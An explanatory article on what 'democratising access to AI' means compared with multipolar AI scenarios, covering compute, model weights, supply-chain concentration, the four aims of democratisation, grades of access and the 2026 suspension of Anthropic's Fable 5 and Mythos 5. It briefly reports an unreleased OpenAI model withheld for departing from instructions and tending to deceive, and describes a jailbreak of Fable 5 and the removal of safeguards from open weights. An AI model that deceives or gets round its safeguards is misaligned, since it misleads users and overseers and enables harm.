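# Broad access to AI and multipolar AI scenarios: what each term means and how they differ

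## Background: how advanced AI is made, supplied and controlled

"Democratising access to AI" and "multipolar scenario" are terms from the debate about who will benefit from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and who will control it. Democratising access usually means letting many people use advanced AI systems or build on them, although people also speak of "democratising" the development, profits and governance of AI. Broad access is a neutral term for a situation in which many people or organisations can use an advanced system, on whatever terms. A multipolar scenario is a future in which AI becomes very powerful and no single actor can dominate the rest.

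Broad access to AI and multipolarity can exist without each other. A world is multipolar when it has several poles, meaning actors strong enough that no other can simply impose its will on them. If a billion people use one company's model and nobody else has anything close to it, access is broad, but there is only one pole, insofar as AI determines who is a pole. If three rival governments instead each build a model of about equal strength and don't let any citizen, firm or university use it, the world is multipolar but has hardly any access.

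OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published at the end of September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) gives the same figure for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and adds that it has more than 100 million paying subscribers, or about one for every twelve weekly users. OpenAI is not the only supplier to claim a billion users. According to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish news report, Google claims a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta claimed more than a billion for its own assistant in autumn 2025. These figures can't be used to rank the three companies, because a monthly count includes people who open an app only once in four weeks, and a weekly count can miss them.

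### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that combines those numbers with an input to calculate an output. The weights start out random. During training, a computer runs the model on a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After a huge number of these adjustments, the model predicts text well. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on tasks where a program can check the result, such as in mathematics or programming. The trained model is a file that costs a great deal to produce but almost nothing to copy.

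Running the model, which engineers call inference, is separate from training it. The operator loads the weights onto chips, which calculate the reply to a user's question piece by piece. The weights don't change as the model runs, so one training effort can serve a billion people, but every reply uses chip time and electricity. Training and inference both require compute, meaning chips and computing capacity.

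The research institute Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, about 17 times its capacity two years earlier. Over the same period the electrical capacity of its computers rose from roughly 0.2 gigawatts to 1.9 gigawatts, enough to supply about 1.5 million average American homes. OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. Its revenue does not yet cover such spending. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that the company will use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

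"Trained once, run many times" therefore describes a single model better than it describes a company's spending on compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and training and serving users. Final training runs of finished models probably took up less than half of the research and training share, since most of that share went to research and experiments in 2024. The company decides how to divide its compute, and the public has no say. For the most part, chips that serve users one month can be used to develop the next model the month after.

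### Who has the weights

Anyone with a model's weights and enough compute can run the model, so what a user can do with it depends greatly on where the weights are stored.

In hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the supplier operates, and the user reaches the model through an app or an API, a programming interface that lets one piece of software call another. The supplier can change the model overnight, raise the price, refuse certain kinds of request or close an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights, and the developer cannot take them back. The download does not include hardware, however, and the largest open-weight models need servers that few private individuals own. Several other grades of access lie between and beyond these two. The grades differ in how much independent control they give, meaning how far the user can run, change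 or withhold the system without another party's permission.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far from one today. The term also covers models that the public cannot use. TVN24, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model too often departed from its instructions and tended to deceive. The next day, the company released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper and nearly as advanced model. The public can therefore have very wide access to AI without having access to the best model a developer has made.

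The number of organisations with a frontier model depends on which models count as frontier. Epoch AI follows five developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Its median estimates of their computing capacity range from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI to 1.7 million for OpenAI. All five belong to American companies, so the list is incomplete. Akimitsu's study of market concentration, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds that the use of frontier models is spread across a dozen providers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of 36 major model providers, many of them well short of the frontier. Even by the largest of these counts, a few dozen organisations make models that more than a billion people use.

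Zhang (2026), in *The democratization of AI stopped at the wrong layer*, complains that using a model has become easy while it is "almost impossible to make one". That is about right for frontier models but not for AI in general, since universities, national laboratories and independent institutes also develop their own models. Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center are more precise in *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026). From thirty-six interviews and a survey of nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards, they found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else. Their interviewees build or study such alternatives, so the findings may be more favorable than a customer's experience would be.

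### The layers of supply

Suppose a clinic uses an app that writes up doctors' notes. The app sends each recording to a model provider, which runs its model on computing capacity rented from a cloud company's data centre. The data centre holds chips that one firm designed and another manufactured, using machines from a third. Each of these businesses can halt the clinic's note-taking by refusing to supply the next one along, and the clinic has no similar power over them.

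Cen and colleagues call an organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and they place end-users furthest downstream. Four layers upstream of the user matter most for questions of power.

| Layer | Examples | What the holder can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, TSMC, ASML | New hardware, and the machines that make it |
| Data centres | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud | Computing capacity |
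| Trained models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral | The weights, or hosted access to them |
| Applications | Character.AI, Microsoft's Copilot | The finished tool |

The user comes after the last of these layers because nobody further along depends on what the user does with the tool. This simplifies what Cen and colleagues describe as a network with loops, based on relationships among some 9,700 organisations that they extracted from more than 13,000 public documents. For instance, users' data flows back to improve the models, and users also pay. But each user depends on every layer above, while no supplier depends on any one person's data or subscription.

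The layers differ a good deal in how many firms share them. Akimitsu measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market. A single firm gives 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms give 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal firms. The use of frontier models scores about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms, and cloud computing scores 1,410, or about seven. American competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. The layers further upstream are much more concentrated. High-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, the step that joins the parts of a chip together, scores 8,100. Leading-edge lithography, the printing of the finest circuits, scores 10,000 because one company supplies all the machines.

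An index of market shares measures the number and relative size of sellers, but not whether one seller's product is far better than the rest. Use of models could be split equally among nine firms even if one were well ahead in capability. The index can also be low when a few firms hold most of the total. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Five equal owners of 71% would contribute only about 1,000 points to the index.

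Developers of frontier models often rent their computing hardware from other companies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Google owns a vast stock of chips, which Epoch AI says it divides between its own AI laboratory, other internal uses and outside customers. Anthropic both rents from Google and competes with it. A developer can therefore have full control of its model's weights and still need another company's consent to run them on a large scale.

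*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes AI hardware as excludable, meaning that an owner or a government can keep people away from it, and judges it much more difficult to restrict access to data, algorithms or trained models. Somebody can secretly copy a file of weights, but not a data centre. Akimitsu adds that the danger at the most concentrated layers is losing the input altogether, since the input is such a small part of the final product's cost that a higher price would barely raise it. He also notes that these layers are often in foreign or state hands, beyond the reach of competition law, so governments fight over them with export controls and industrial policy. A state therefore has power over AI if a necessary supplier is in its territory, even if it has never trained a model.

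### Power and help

Power here means the ability to get one's way against resistance, a definition that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. A person can get a great deal of help from a tool without gaining power in this sense.

*Automatic Authorities* (2024), a philosophical study of power and AI, makes a closely related distinction between "power to" and "power over". On the broadest reading, "power to" is simply ability, while "power over" is a relation between two parties. A tenant who uses a chatbot to understand her lease and draft a letter to her landlord gains "power to", because she can now do something she couldn't do before. She finds out whether she has also gained power over the landlord only when he refuses her request. If the law is on her side and he was counting on her ignorance, she may well prevail. If he has the same chatbot, both of them will write better letters,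 but he will keep the advantage of owning the flat.

So help can turn into power, especially when only one side has it. "Power to" can also be defined more narrowly as a social group's ability to affect collective decisions. A population with good tools might organise better, find out more and press its government harder, which would count as power under the narrower definition too. How often this happens has to be established by evidence and, under that definition, can't be inferred from the number of users.

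The same test applies between a user and a supplier. Suppose the supplier wants to retire a model and a subscriber objects. The supplier will retire it anyway, and the subscriber's only real recourse is to leave. Leaving helps a fair amount if there are a dozen comparable providers, but not at all if there is only one. A hundred million subscribers could put pressure on the supplier by cancelling together, but they would first have to coordinate. A government that uses the same product also depends on the supplier for it, but it can answer a refusal with laws, taxes and courts, which are powers that don't come from its access to AI.

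## The four aims called "democratising AI"

A company can claim to be "democratising AI" by giving away its chatbot, a government by renting out chips below the market price, and a panel of citizens by voting on a model's rules. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) sorted such claims into four aims: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits or its governance. They looked mainly at AI companies because of their influence over all four. The aims often support each other but can conflict, and someone who promises only to "democratise AI" hasn't said which aim they would put first.

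### Use, development, profits and governance

Democratising the use of AI means making it easier for a wide range of people to use it. The usual reason is to let more people enjoy its benefits, such as entertainment, higher productivity, medical advice for those who live far from a doctor, and help with a formal complaint for those who struggle with the official language. Developers also learn from a large public, which will find uses and misuses that an internal team would not have thought to test. Methods include lower prices, simpler interfaces, advice for firms that want to use a tool in their work and, in some regions, better internet connections. Developers who fear misuse can opt for staged release, in which they publish a small version of a model, watch how people use it, and weigh the risks and benefits of a more powerful version before publishing that too. The pauses also give institutions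 time to adapt.

Democratising development means helping more people take part in designing and building AI. Its supporters expect faster innovation, products that suit people unlike the narrow group who work at the leading laboratories, and more outside scrutiny of models. Seger and colleagues are wary of faster innovation because it may leave safety policy behind. The methods include sharing models to varying degrees, up to full download, granting compute, teaching people to program, and giving them tools that require no programming. Contributors also need somebody to organise them. More than 1,000 volunteer developers around the world built the language model BLOOM, which works in 46 languages, over about a year, but they relied on the company Hugging Face to coordinate the project and the French government to fund it.

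Democratising profits means sharing the money made from AI more widely. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said it would be a failure if most of the value created by AI went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. Wider sharing might keep the gap between rich and poor countries from growing, support people who lose their jobs to automation, and compensate those whose writing and art went into the training data. Governments can tax and redistribute profits, companies can give to charity, and developers can pay for licensed data.

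Another method is the Windfall Clause, a voluntary pledge that would bind companies once they signed it. A signatory would have to donate a meaningful part of its profits in any year in which they exceeded a substantial fraction of the world's economic output, for example 1%. The money would go to a "Distributor", which would look for projects that did the most for human welfare. The world produces more than $100 trillion a year, so a threshold of 1% means over $1 trillion in annual profit, far more than any company has ever made. Signing therefore costs a company little today. The beneficiaries would not necessarily have any say in how the Distributor spent the money, so a company could share its profits widely while letting very few people take part in its decisions.

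The fourth aim, democratising governance, is to give a wider group of people influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI is used, developed and shared. Its supporters worry about leaving such decisions to one company under competitive pressure. Seger and colleagues draw a comparison with the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which they blame largely on cost-cutting by BP. They also point out that some questions, such as how much risk is acceptable or what counts as fair, have no technical answer.

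The public can have its say through existing legislatures and regulators, through bodies that bring companies together with charities and academics, or through online consultation. Participants in open consultations select themselves, a problem that representative deliberation is meant to avoid. The organisers draw a random sample that mirrors the population, give its members access to experts and interested parties, and let them discuss the question and make recommendations. Meta tried this in its Community Forums, first in several countries and then on a nearly global scale. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) counts these forums among the first steps towards democratic AI, along with Collective Constitutional AI, a project of the developer Anthropic. The paper proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels" for judging how far an organisation has gone. If the company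 chose the question and remains free to ignore the recommendations, the members' role is only advisory.

### A restricted tool with shared products

Seger and colleagues observe that "democratisation" in the first three senses is almost a synonym for more access to a tool, to the work of building it or to the money it earns. Democratising governance gives people a say in how much access there should be, and they may want less. Governments already restrict certain medicines, sign treaties on nuclear weapons and regulate laboratories that hold dangerous materials. If the public wanted similar rules for some AI models, a government that introduced them in response would democratise the governance of AI while reducing its use.

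Their clearest example is an AI system that discovers drugs. Few people other than pharmaceutical researchers would benefit much from using it, but anyone who had it could easily repurpose it to look for toxins for use as chemical weapons. Opening it to everyone would therefore add a little benefit and a lot of risk. Seger and colleagues suggest that a designated user could run the system in a controlled setting and the resulting medicines could go to anyone who needs them.

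Restricting the tool doesn't by itself get the medicines to patients. A licensed laboratory might sell them only to the rich, so somebody also has to decide their price and distribution. If a company's directors decided all of this in private, governance would not be democratised, though patients might do just as well. Governance would be democratic if a legislature or a citizens' assembly set the terms, even if the public didn't use the tool.

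The medicines fit awkwardly under "profits", because a cheap drug isn't a share of anyone's earnings. In an earlier version of Seger's list, summarised in the LessWrong forum post *4 ways to think about democratizing AI*, the aim was to spread the "benefits" of AI, a word that covers the medicines. "Profits" is narrower but easier to check, since a company has to keep accounts.

Seger and colleagues conclude that "AI democratisation" is a mostly unfortunate term. Using it to mean wide availability implies that a democratic process would have chosen wide availability, though usually no such process has taken place. Speakers who mean only that everyone can have access to AI should use a less loaded phrase, such as "broad accessibility".

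Researchers are no more careful with the term than companies are. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) reports one author's review of machine learning and language processing papers that used "democratization" as an explicit theme. Of these papers, 75% stated no goal and 59% didn't explain how democratisation would be achieved. Where papers did state a goal, it was mainly wider access and use, particularly for people without expertise.

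### Does a majority's wish settle the matter?

Seger and colleagues also argue that governance takes precedence over the other three aims. On their account, the word "democratisation" gets its moral and political value from the idea that people decide for themselves. If people decide democratically to restrict a model, a company can't cite democracy as its reason for releasing it.

This argument about the word is convincing, but it doesn't show that the majority was right, or that the people who lose the tool have no complaint. Suppose a country votes to ban artificial voices because most people find them unsettling. People who cannot speak and use such a voice to talk to their families lose far more than the majority gains, but they were too few to win the vote. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley criticises a "homogenizing" idea of democracy, in which the majority already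 holds the true values and society should push minorities into going along. He contrasts this with the norms that restrain majorities, such as those that prevent Christians from forcing other people to attend church.

Seger and colleagues' account allows for this objection. They count constitutional protections for individuals and minorities among democratic processes, and they want decisions to reflect the will of the people affected, who may not be the same as the electorate. They also hold that a decision can be legitimate even if the losers think it wrong, as long as the losers accept that the process was fair and well-considered. People who cannot speak might accept a general ban if voters had heard them and granted them an exemption, but would have little reason to accept one if voters had never considered them.

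A majority's wish to restrict a tool therefore carries the most weight when the tool endangers people who never agreed to the risk and when those who lose access keep most of what they valued. The drug-discovery system meets both conditions, because a chemical weapon kills bystanders and people denied the tool still get the medicines, but the ban on artificial voices meets neither. The minority can still have a strong claim to an exception after a vote has settled who has the authority to decide, and perhaps what the law will be.

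The timing of the decision also matters, because a government can lift a restriction later but nobody can recall published weights. A public that deliberates after a release therefore has much less left to decide. Meta at first gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to academic researchers and others it approved case by case, but within about a week somebody had leaked them and anyone could download them.

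### Objections to the word and to the aim

Some critics support democracy but object to how companies use the word. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues complain that technology companies talk about democracy without considering how the public could govern AI collectively. They begin with the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a 1950s kit that let children handle uranium at home. Any parent with the money could buy one, but owning it gave them no say in nuclear policy.

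In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people take a direct part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. This demand is a version of the aim that Seger and colleagues rank highest. He does not object to wide access in the paper, although its title might suggest otherwise. The first of his five objections is that the demand rests on weak grounds. He is also wary of adding another layer of bureaucracy to government. A hospital that uses AI to read scans, for instance, may already answer to a medical regulator, a health ministry and, through them, a parliament. A public consultation on every setting of the software would take up a great deal of patients' and doctors' time, and the people with the most time to spare would have the most influence.

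Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply to sceptics in general. They describe eight arguments against democratising AI as "traps" that seem plausible at first but rest on misconceptions. They concede that democratising AI may well have drawbacks and ask only that nobody dismiss it too early or for bad reasons. Himmelreich could accept this conclusion without giving up his objections.

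A better answer to his complaint about too many people in too many decisions is to limit both what democratic governance covers and who takes part. Ovadya and colleagues consider it particularly valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole, which would leave the settings of a hospital's software to the regulator. Representative deliberation reduces the burden further, because a sample of the population deliberates instead of everyone. These limits answer much of the complaint, but they don't remove the bureaucracy, since somebody still has to run the assembly. They also don't establish who may bind a company with customers in a hundred countries. Seger and colleagues admit that existing democratic institutions can help only with decisions that stay within the borders of democratic societies.

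In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) distinguishes democratising AI from putting a democratic government in charge of it. The paper is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. Dickens argues that civil liberties have survived so far because power is fairly evenly spread, and that after ASI people would keep them only if its controllers allowed it. An elected government in sole control of ASI would satisfy one idea of democratic governance, but citizens' liberties would still depend on its restraint.

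### What companies promise

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has long used the word broadly. Seger and colleagues quote him as wanting the benefits of advanced AI, access to it and its governance to be "widely and fairly shared". At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called democratisation "the only fair and safe path forward" and, according to The Tribune's *Altman backs PM Modi's democratisation of AI*, warned against centralising the technology in one company or country.

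Two months later he made "Democratization" the first of five principles in OpenAI's *Our principles*. There the company promises to resist AI's potential to concentrate power and says it aims to put truly general AI into as many hands as possible. Shubham (2026), in *"AI should not concentrate power in a few hands," says Sam Altman*, reports that OpenAI considers wider access insufficient and also wants broader governance. In June the company repeated the principle in its public policy agenda (2026).

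OpenAI has thus promised to democratise both the use and the governance of AI. Its large number of users is evidence for the first. Evidence for the second would be a case in which the public and OpenAI disagreed and the public prevailed. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* adds that Altman doesn't present a range of competing suppliers as the alternative to concentrated power. He focuses on equipping users, so OpenAI could remain a central supplier and still describe its work as decentralisation.

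Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar case in a 14-page open letter in August 2026. 444's *Zuckerberg mindenki számára elérhetővé tenné a „szuperintelligens” mesterséges intelligenciát* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says he wants everyone to have "superintelligent" AI to prevent governments, companies or other institutions from having too much power. He announced several open-source models, which would support AI development as well as use, and a $1 billion fund for communities in the parts of the United States where Meta owns and runs data centres. The fund comes closest to sharing profits, but it is based on where people live and offers nothing to users abroad or to those whose work trained the models. None of these measures would give the public a vote on what Meta builds or releases.

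### India and the AI Impact Summit

The Indian government has the most developed official use of the term. Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a government briefing, defines democratisation as making AI accessible, affordable and usable for a wide and diverse set of users. This includes access to computing power, datasets and models as well as finished applications. *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025), a white paper for the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, gives nearly the same definition, though it isn't formal policy. Jain wants start-ups, researchers and public bodies to be able to use AI infrastructure without owning it. Both definitions cover using and developing AI, but not who makes decisions about it.

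Under the Indian programme behind the definition, start-ups and researchers can rent time on more than 38,000 high-end AI chips for 65 rupees an hour, which is less than one US dollar and about a third of the average global price. A national platform called AIKosh offers 7,541 datasets and 273 models, and had 11,000 registered users by December 2025. This makes a real difference to a small laboratory, but it doesn't put India level with the leading developers. Even if every chip were as powerful as an H100, the pool would have only about 2% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

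The scheme also includes a small element of profit-sharing. Jain reports that the government is helping eight start-ups build Indian models by covering up to 25% of their computing costs, with 40% of that support given as grants and 60% in return for equity. The equity carries a claim on future profits, so taxpayers might get something back if one of these companies did very well.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi used the same vocabulary at the summit, calling for AI to become a tool of inclusion and empowerment, particularly for the Global South (PMIndia, *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). The New Delhi Declaration has a section entitled "Democratizing AI Resources" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Ninety countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development endorsed the declaration. Its contents are spread very unevenly across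 the four aims.

| Aim | What the declaration contains |
|---|---|
| Use | A Global AI Impact Commons for copying successful applications; a platform for exchanging ways to widen adoption; guidance on AI skills |
| Development | The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation; a network of scientific institutions; a Trusted AI Commons of shared tools and benchmarks |
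| Profits | A general statement that humanity should share the benefits of AI, with no mechanism for sharing profits |
| Governance | Cooperation between states and other interested parties, with no procedure through which citizens would decide |

The endorsers describe these initiatives as voluntary and only "take note" of the charter, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a text without committing to it. The notes to *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026), a podcast from the think tank Carnegie India, call the charter a "collective commitment", which is stronger than the wording the governments endorsed. On the podcast, Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who chaired the summit's working group on the subject, also discusses MAITRI, a platform meant to connect governments and researchers to shared computing power, data and models. Other participants doubted that supplying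 resources would be enough. At a session covered in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, Martin Tisné warned of "white elephant" data centres that nobody fully uses, and Vilas Dhar compared the idea of AI "diffusion" to trickle-down economics.

On governance, the summit gave governments with little computing power some influence over an international text, though a non-binding one. More than 30 countries took part in Garg's working group, which took its agenda from consultations with them instead of starting from the positions of the countries that lead in AI. Their citizens gained no comparable influence. In *India & the Olympics of AI*, McKey was puzzled to hear speakers at the summit equate spreading AI tools with deepening democracy, since authoritarian governments can spread them quickly too. He observes that the aim of giving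 every country access was broad enough for the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Cuba and Iran all to endorse. Under the declaration, countries are to use AI to benefit their citizens, but each government decides what benefits them.

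## Kinds of access and how much control each gives

A government acting on the New Delhi Declaration could buy chatbot subscriptions for its schools, or it could download an open-weight model and run it in a national data centre. Pupils might not notice the difference in everyday use. But if the chatbot's supplier, or the government of the country where the supplier is based, cut off the subscriptions, the schools would lose the chatbot, whereas they could keep using a model that had already been downloaded.

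*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the release of an AI system from access to it. A developer releases a system by making the model, its data or its code available. Access also depends on whether people have the hardware, money and skill to use what the developer has released. For example, a university may be allowed to download a model but lack the chips to run it. A well-designed app can also give people who can't program access to a closed model.

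### Six questions about access

The answers to six questions are enough to tell most kinds of access apart:

1. Who may use the system?
2. Which of its capabilities may they use?
3. On what terms, and at what price?
4. Can they modify it?
5. Can anyone withdraw it from them?
6. How far does it trail the best model in existence?

Companies that advertise broad access usually mean that anyone may use the product and that it is cheap or free. Customers can't tell from this how far the product trails the best model. The gap matters little to a tenant who wants help with a lease, but a great deal to a firm or state whose rival has the better model.

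Users' independent control over an AI system depends mainly on whether they can modify it and whether anyone can take it away from them. A customer with hosted access has no independent control. Anyone who has downloaded the weights and has suitable chips has more, because they can run and change the model themselves. But they can't withhold it from others, who can download their own copies. The developer could have withheld the model, but gave up that ability by publishing the weights.

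### From internal use to full release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks ways of releasing a model from fully closed to fully open, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Its levels are fully closed, staged release, hosted access through an app, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. An app and an API give users about equally little independent control. The choice between them matters less than whether the developer admits only selected partners and whether customers can adapt the model.

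If a developer keeps a model for internal use, outsiders can't run it and may not even know it exists. The developer sometimes shares the model's outputs with them. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind at first gave biologists the model's predictions for the COVID-19 virus but no way to run the model. The biologists could use these predictions however they liked but couldn't make the model produce others.

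A developer can also give access only to selected partners, such as security firms or universities. If it keeps the weights on its own servers, the partners can use the model before everyone else, but the developer can cut them off at any time. If it sends them the weights, they can run and change the model, and the developer has to rely on their discretion. Solaiman considers this restriction unreliable because researchers share files with one another. Leaks can also disrupt a plan to release a model in stages. Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

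The public usually gets hosted access. Shevlane uses the term structured access for a controlled interaction in which people can use a model but don't get enough information to build an altered version. He observes that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer who uploads the weights shares the information, while one who hosts the model lets people use the tool and can allow some uses but not others.

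For this to work, the supplier has to control how people use the model. With GPT-3, for instance, OpenAI classed some uses as generally safe, such as picking out keywords, and prohibited others, such as spam. It judged more sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. The supplier also has to stop users from getting around these rules by altering or copying the model. Keeping the weights secret largely prevents this, but a user can still ask the model a huge number of questions and train a new model on the answers, which is called distillation. Limiting the number of questions makes this harder.

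Shevlane argues that a developer can't get the same result by publishing an incomplete model. Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive replies published their chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text. People either got no text or found substitute code online and had the whole chatbot, including its offensive replies.

A customer with hosted access controls her questions, the answers she has saved and any software she has built around the model, while the supplier controls the rest. She can also switch to another supplier.

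Some suppliers also offer fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a customer's own examples. A law firm might send in a thousand contracts so that the model learns the house style. The supplier does the training on its own computers and can vet the examples first. The firm decides what the model learns, within the supplier's rules, but never receives the altered weights. If the supplier withdraws the model, the firm still has its contracts but loses the benefit of the training.

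With open weights, a user who has the hardware can fine-tune the model without anyone's approval, remove its safeguards and keep the same version for as long as she likes. Solaiman and colleagues calculated the hardware needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 810 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes 11 chips. Working with very long documents takes another 123 gigabytes, for a total of 933 gigabytes, or 12 chips. The 12 chips cost about $300,000, at about $25,000 each, not counting servers, electricity and staff.

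Storing each weight less precisely, in one byte, reduces the minimum to eight chips and $200,000. Fine-tuning the whole model takes 3,250 gigabytes of memory, or about 41 chips, though cheaper methods adjust only a small part of it. These figures date from early 2025, and prices and models have changed since. Small models need far less hardware, and one with 8 billion weights, which DeepSeek derived from a larger model, could already run on a personal computer.

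Few individuals would buy eight chips to ask a model some questions, but they can use a copy hosted by a company instead. The recommended chips for DeepSeek v3, another open-weight model, cost $256,000, while hosted access cost $1.10 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). The price of the chips would have bought more than 230 billion tokens. Hosted access therefore makes sense for most people even when the weights are open. They still depend on a supplier, but any company with enough chips can host the same weights. If one host drops the model or raises its price, they can get the same model from another. Customers of a closed model can do this only if the developer lets other companies host it.

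A full release adds the training data and the code. EleutherAI, a research collective, released its GPT-J and GPT-Neo models this way, along with the Pile, a text collection of about 1,350 gigabytes. Users can then check what a model learned from and repeat the training with their own changes. This comes closest to the developer's own control. Storing that much data is manageable, but retraining a large model takes far more computing than running it, so few users could make full use of a full release.

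Shevlane uses a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld to argue that publishing a model gives each user the freedom to use their own copy as they like, but no power over how others use theirs. He also doubts that people with little power would gain most from publication. If handcuffs were freely available, the police would benefit most, because the law allows them to make arrests. Similarly, an employee can't simply decide to use the firm's surveillance software on her boss. Structured access, by contrast, gives developers a great deal of power, and Shevlane suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for it.

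### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. It gave Mythos 5 to only a small number of partners who defend computer systems, because the model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had much stronger safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that these included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and block the model from answering them. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those requests instead.

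Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called government officials about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that its researchers had found for Fable 5. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company was given 90 minutes to withdraw it and no details of the threat.

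At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, to whom the order didn't apply. By about ten o'clock, users had lost access to Fable 5, which Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". An order to a single company had cut them all off in less than five hours.

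Customers lost Anthropic's best model but could still use its others. Replacing it could still take a lot of work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised businesses to look for every internal tool, sales platform and automated process that might use either model. Some of these switch automatically to a supplier's newest model, so a company could have been relying on Fable 5 without choosing it.

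Officials feared that hostile users could reach Mythos's cyber abilities through the public version. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official also said that Anthropic's response had damaged trust. Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic had also given the government an argument by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought officials had taken the company at its word.

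Anthropic replied that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and they found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Every model tested could also reproduce Amazon's one example of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic added that probably no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done under a statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

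Anthropic has published far more than the government on the technical question, which makes its case easier to examine but doesn't make it impartial. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's reaction seemed far out of proportion to it, though Anthropic had given her the report. FOX Business' sources disagreed about Anthropic's conduct. One said the company had dismissed the first warnings, while another, close to the company, denied that it had ever refused to fix anything.

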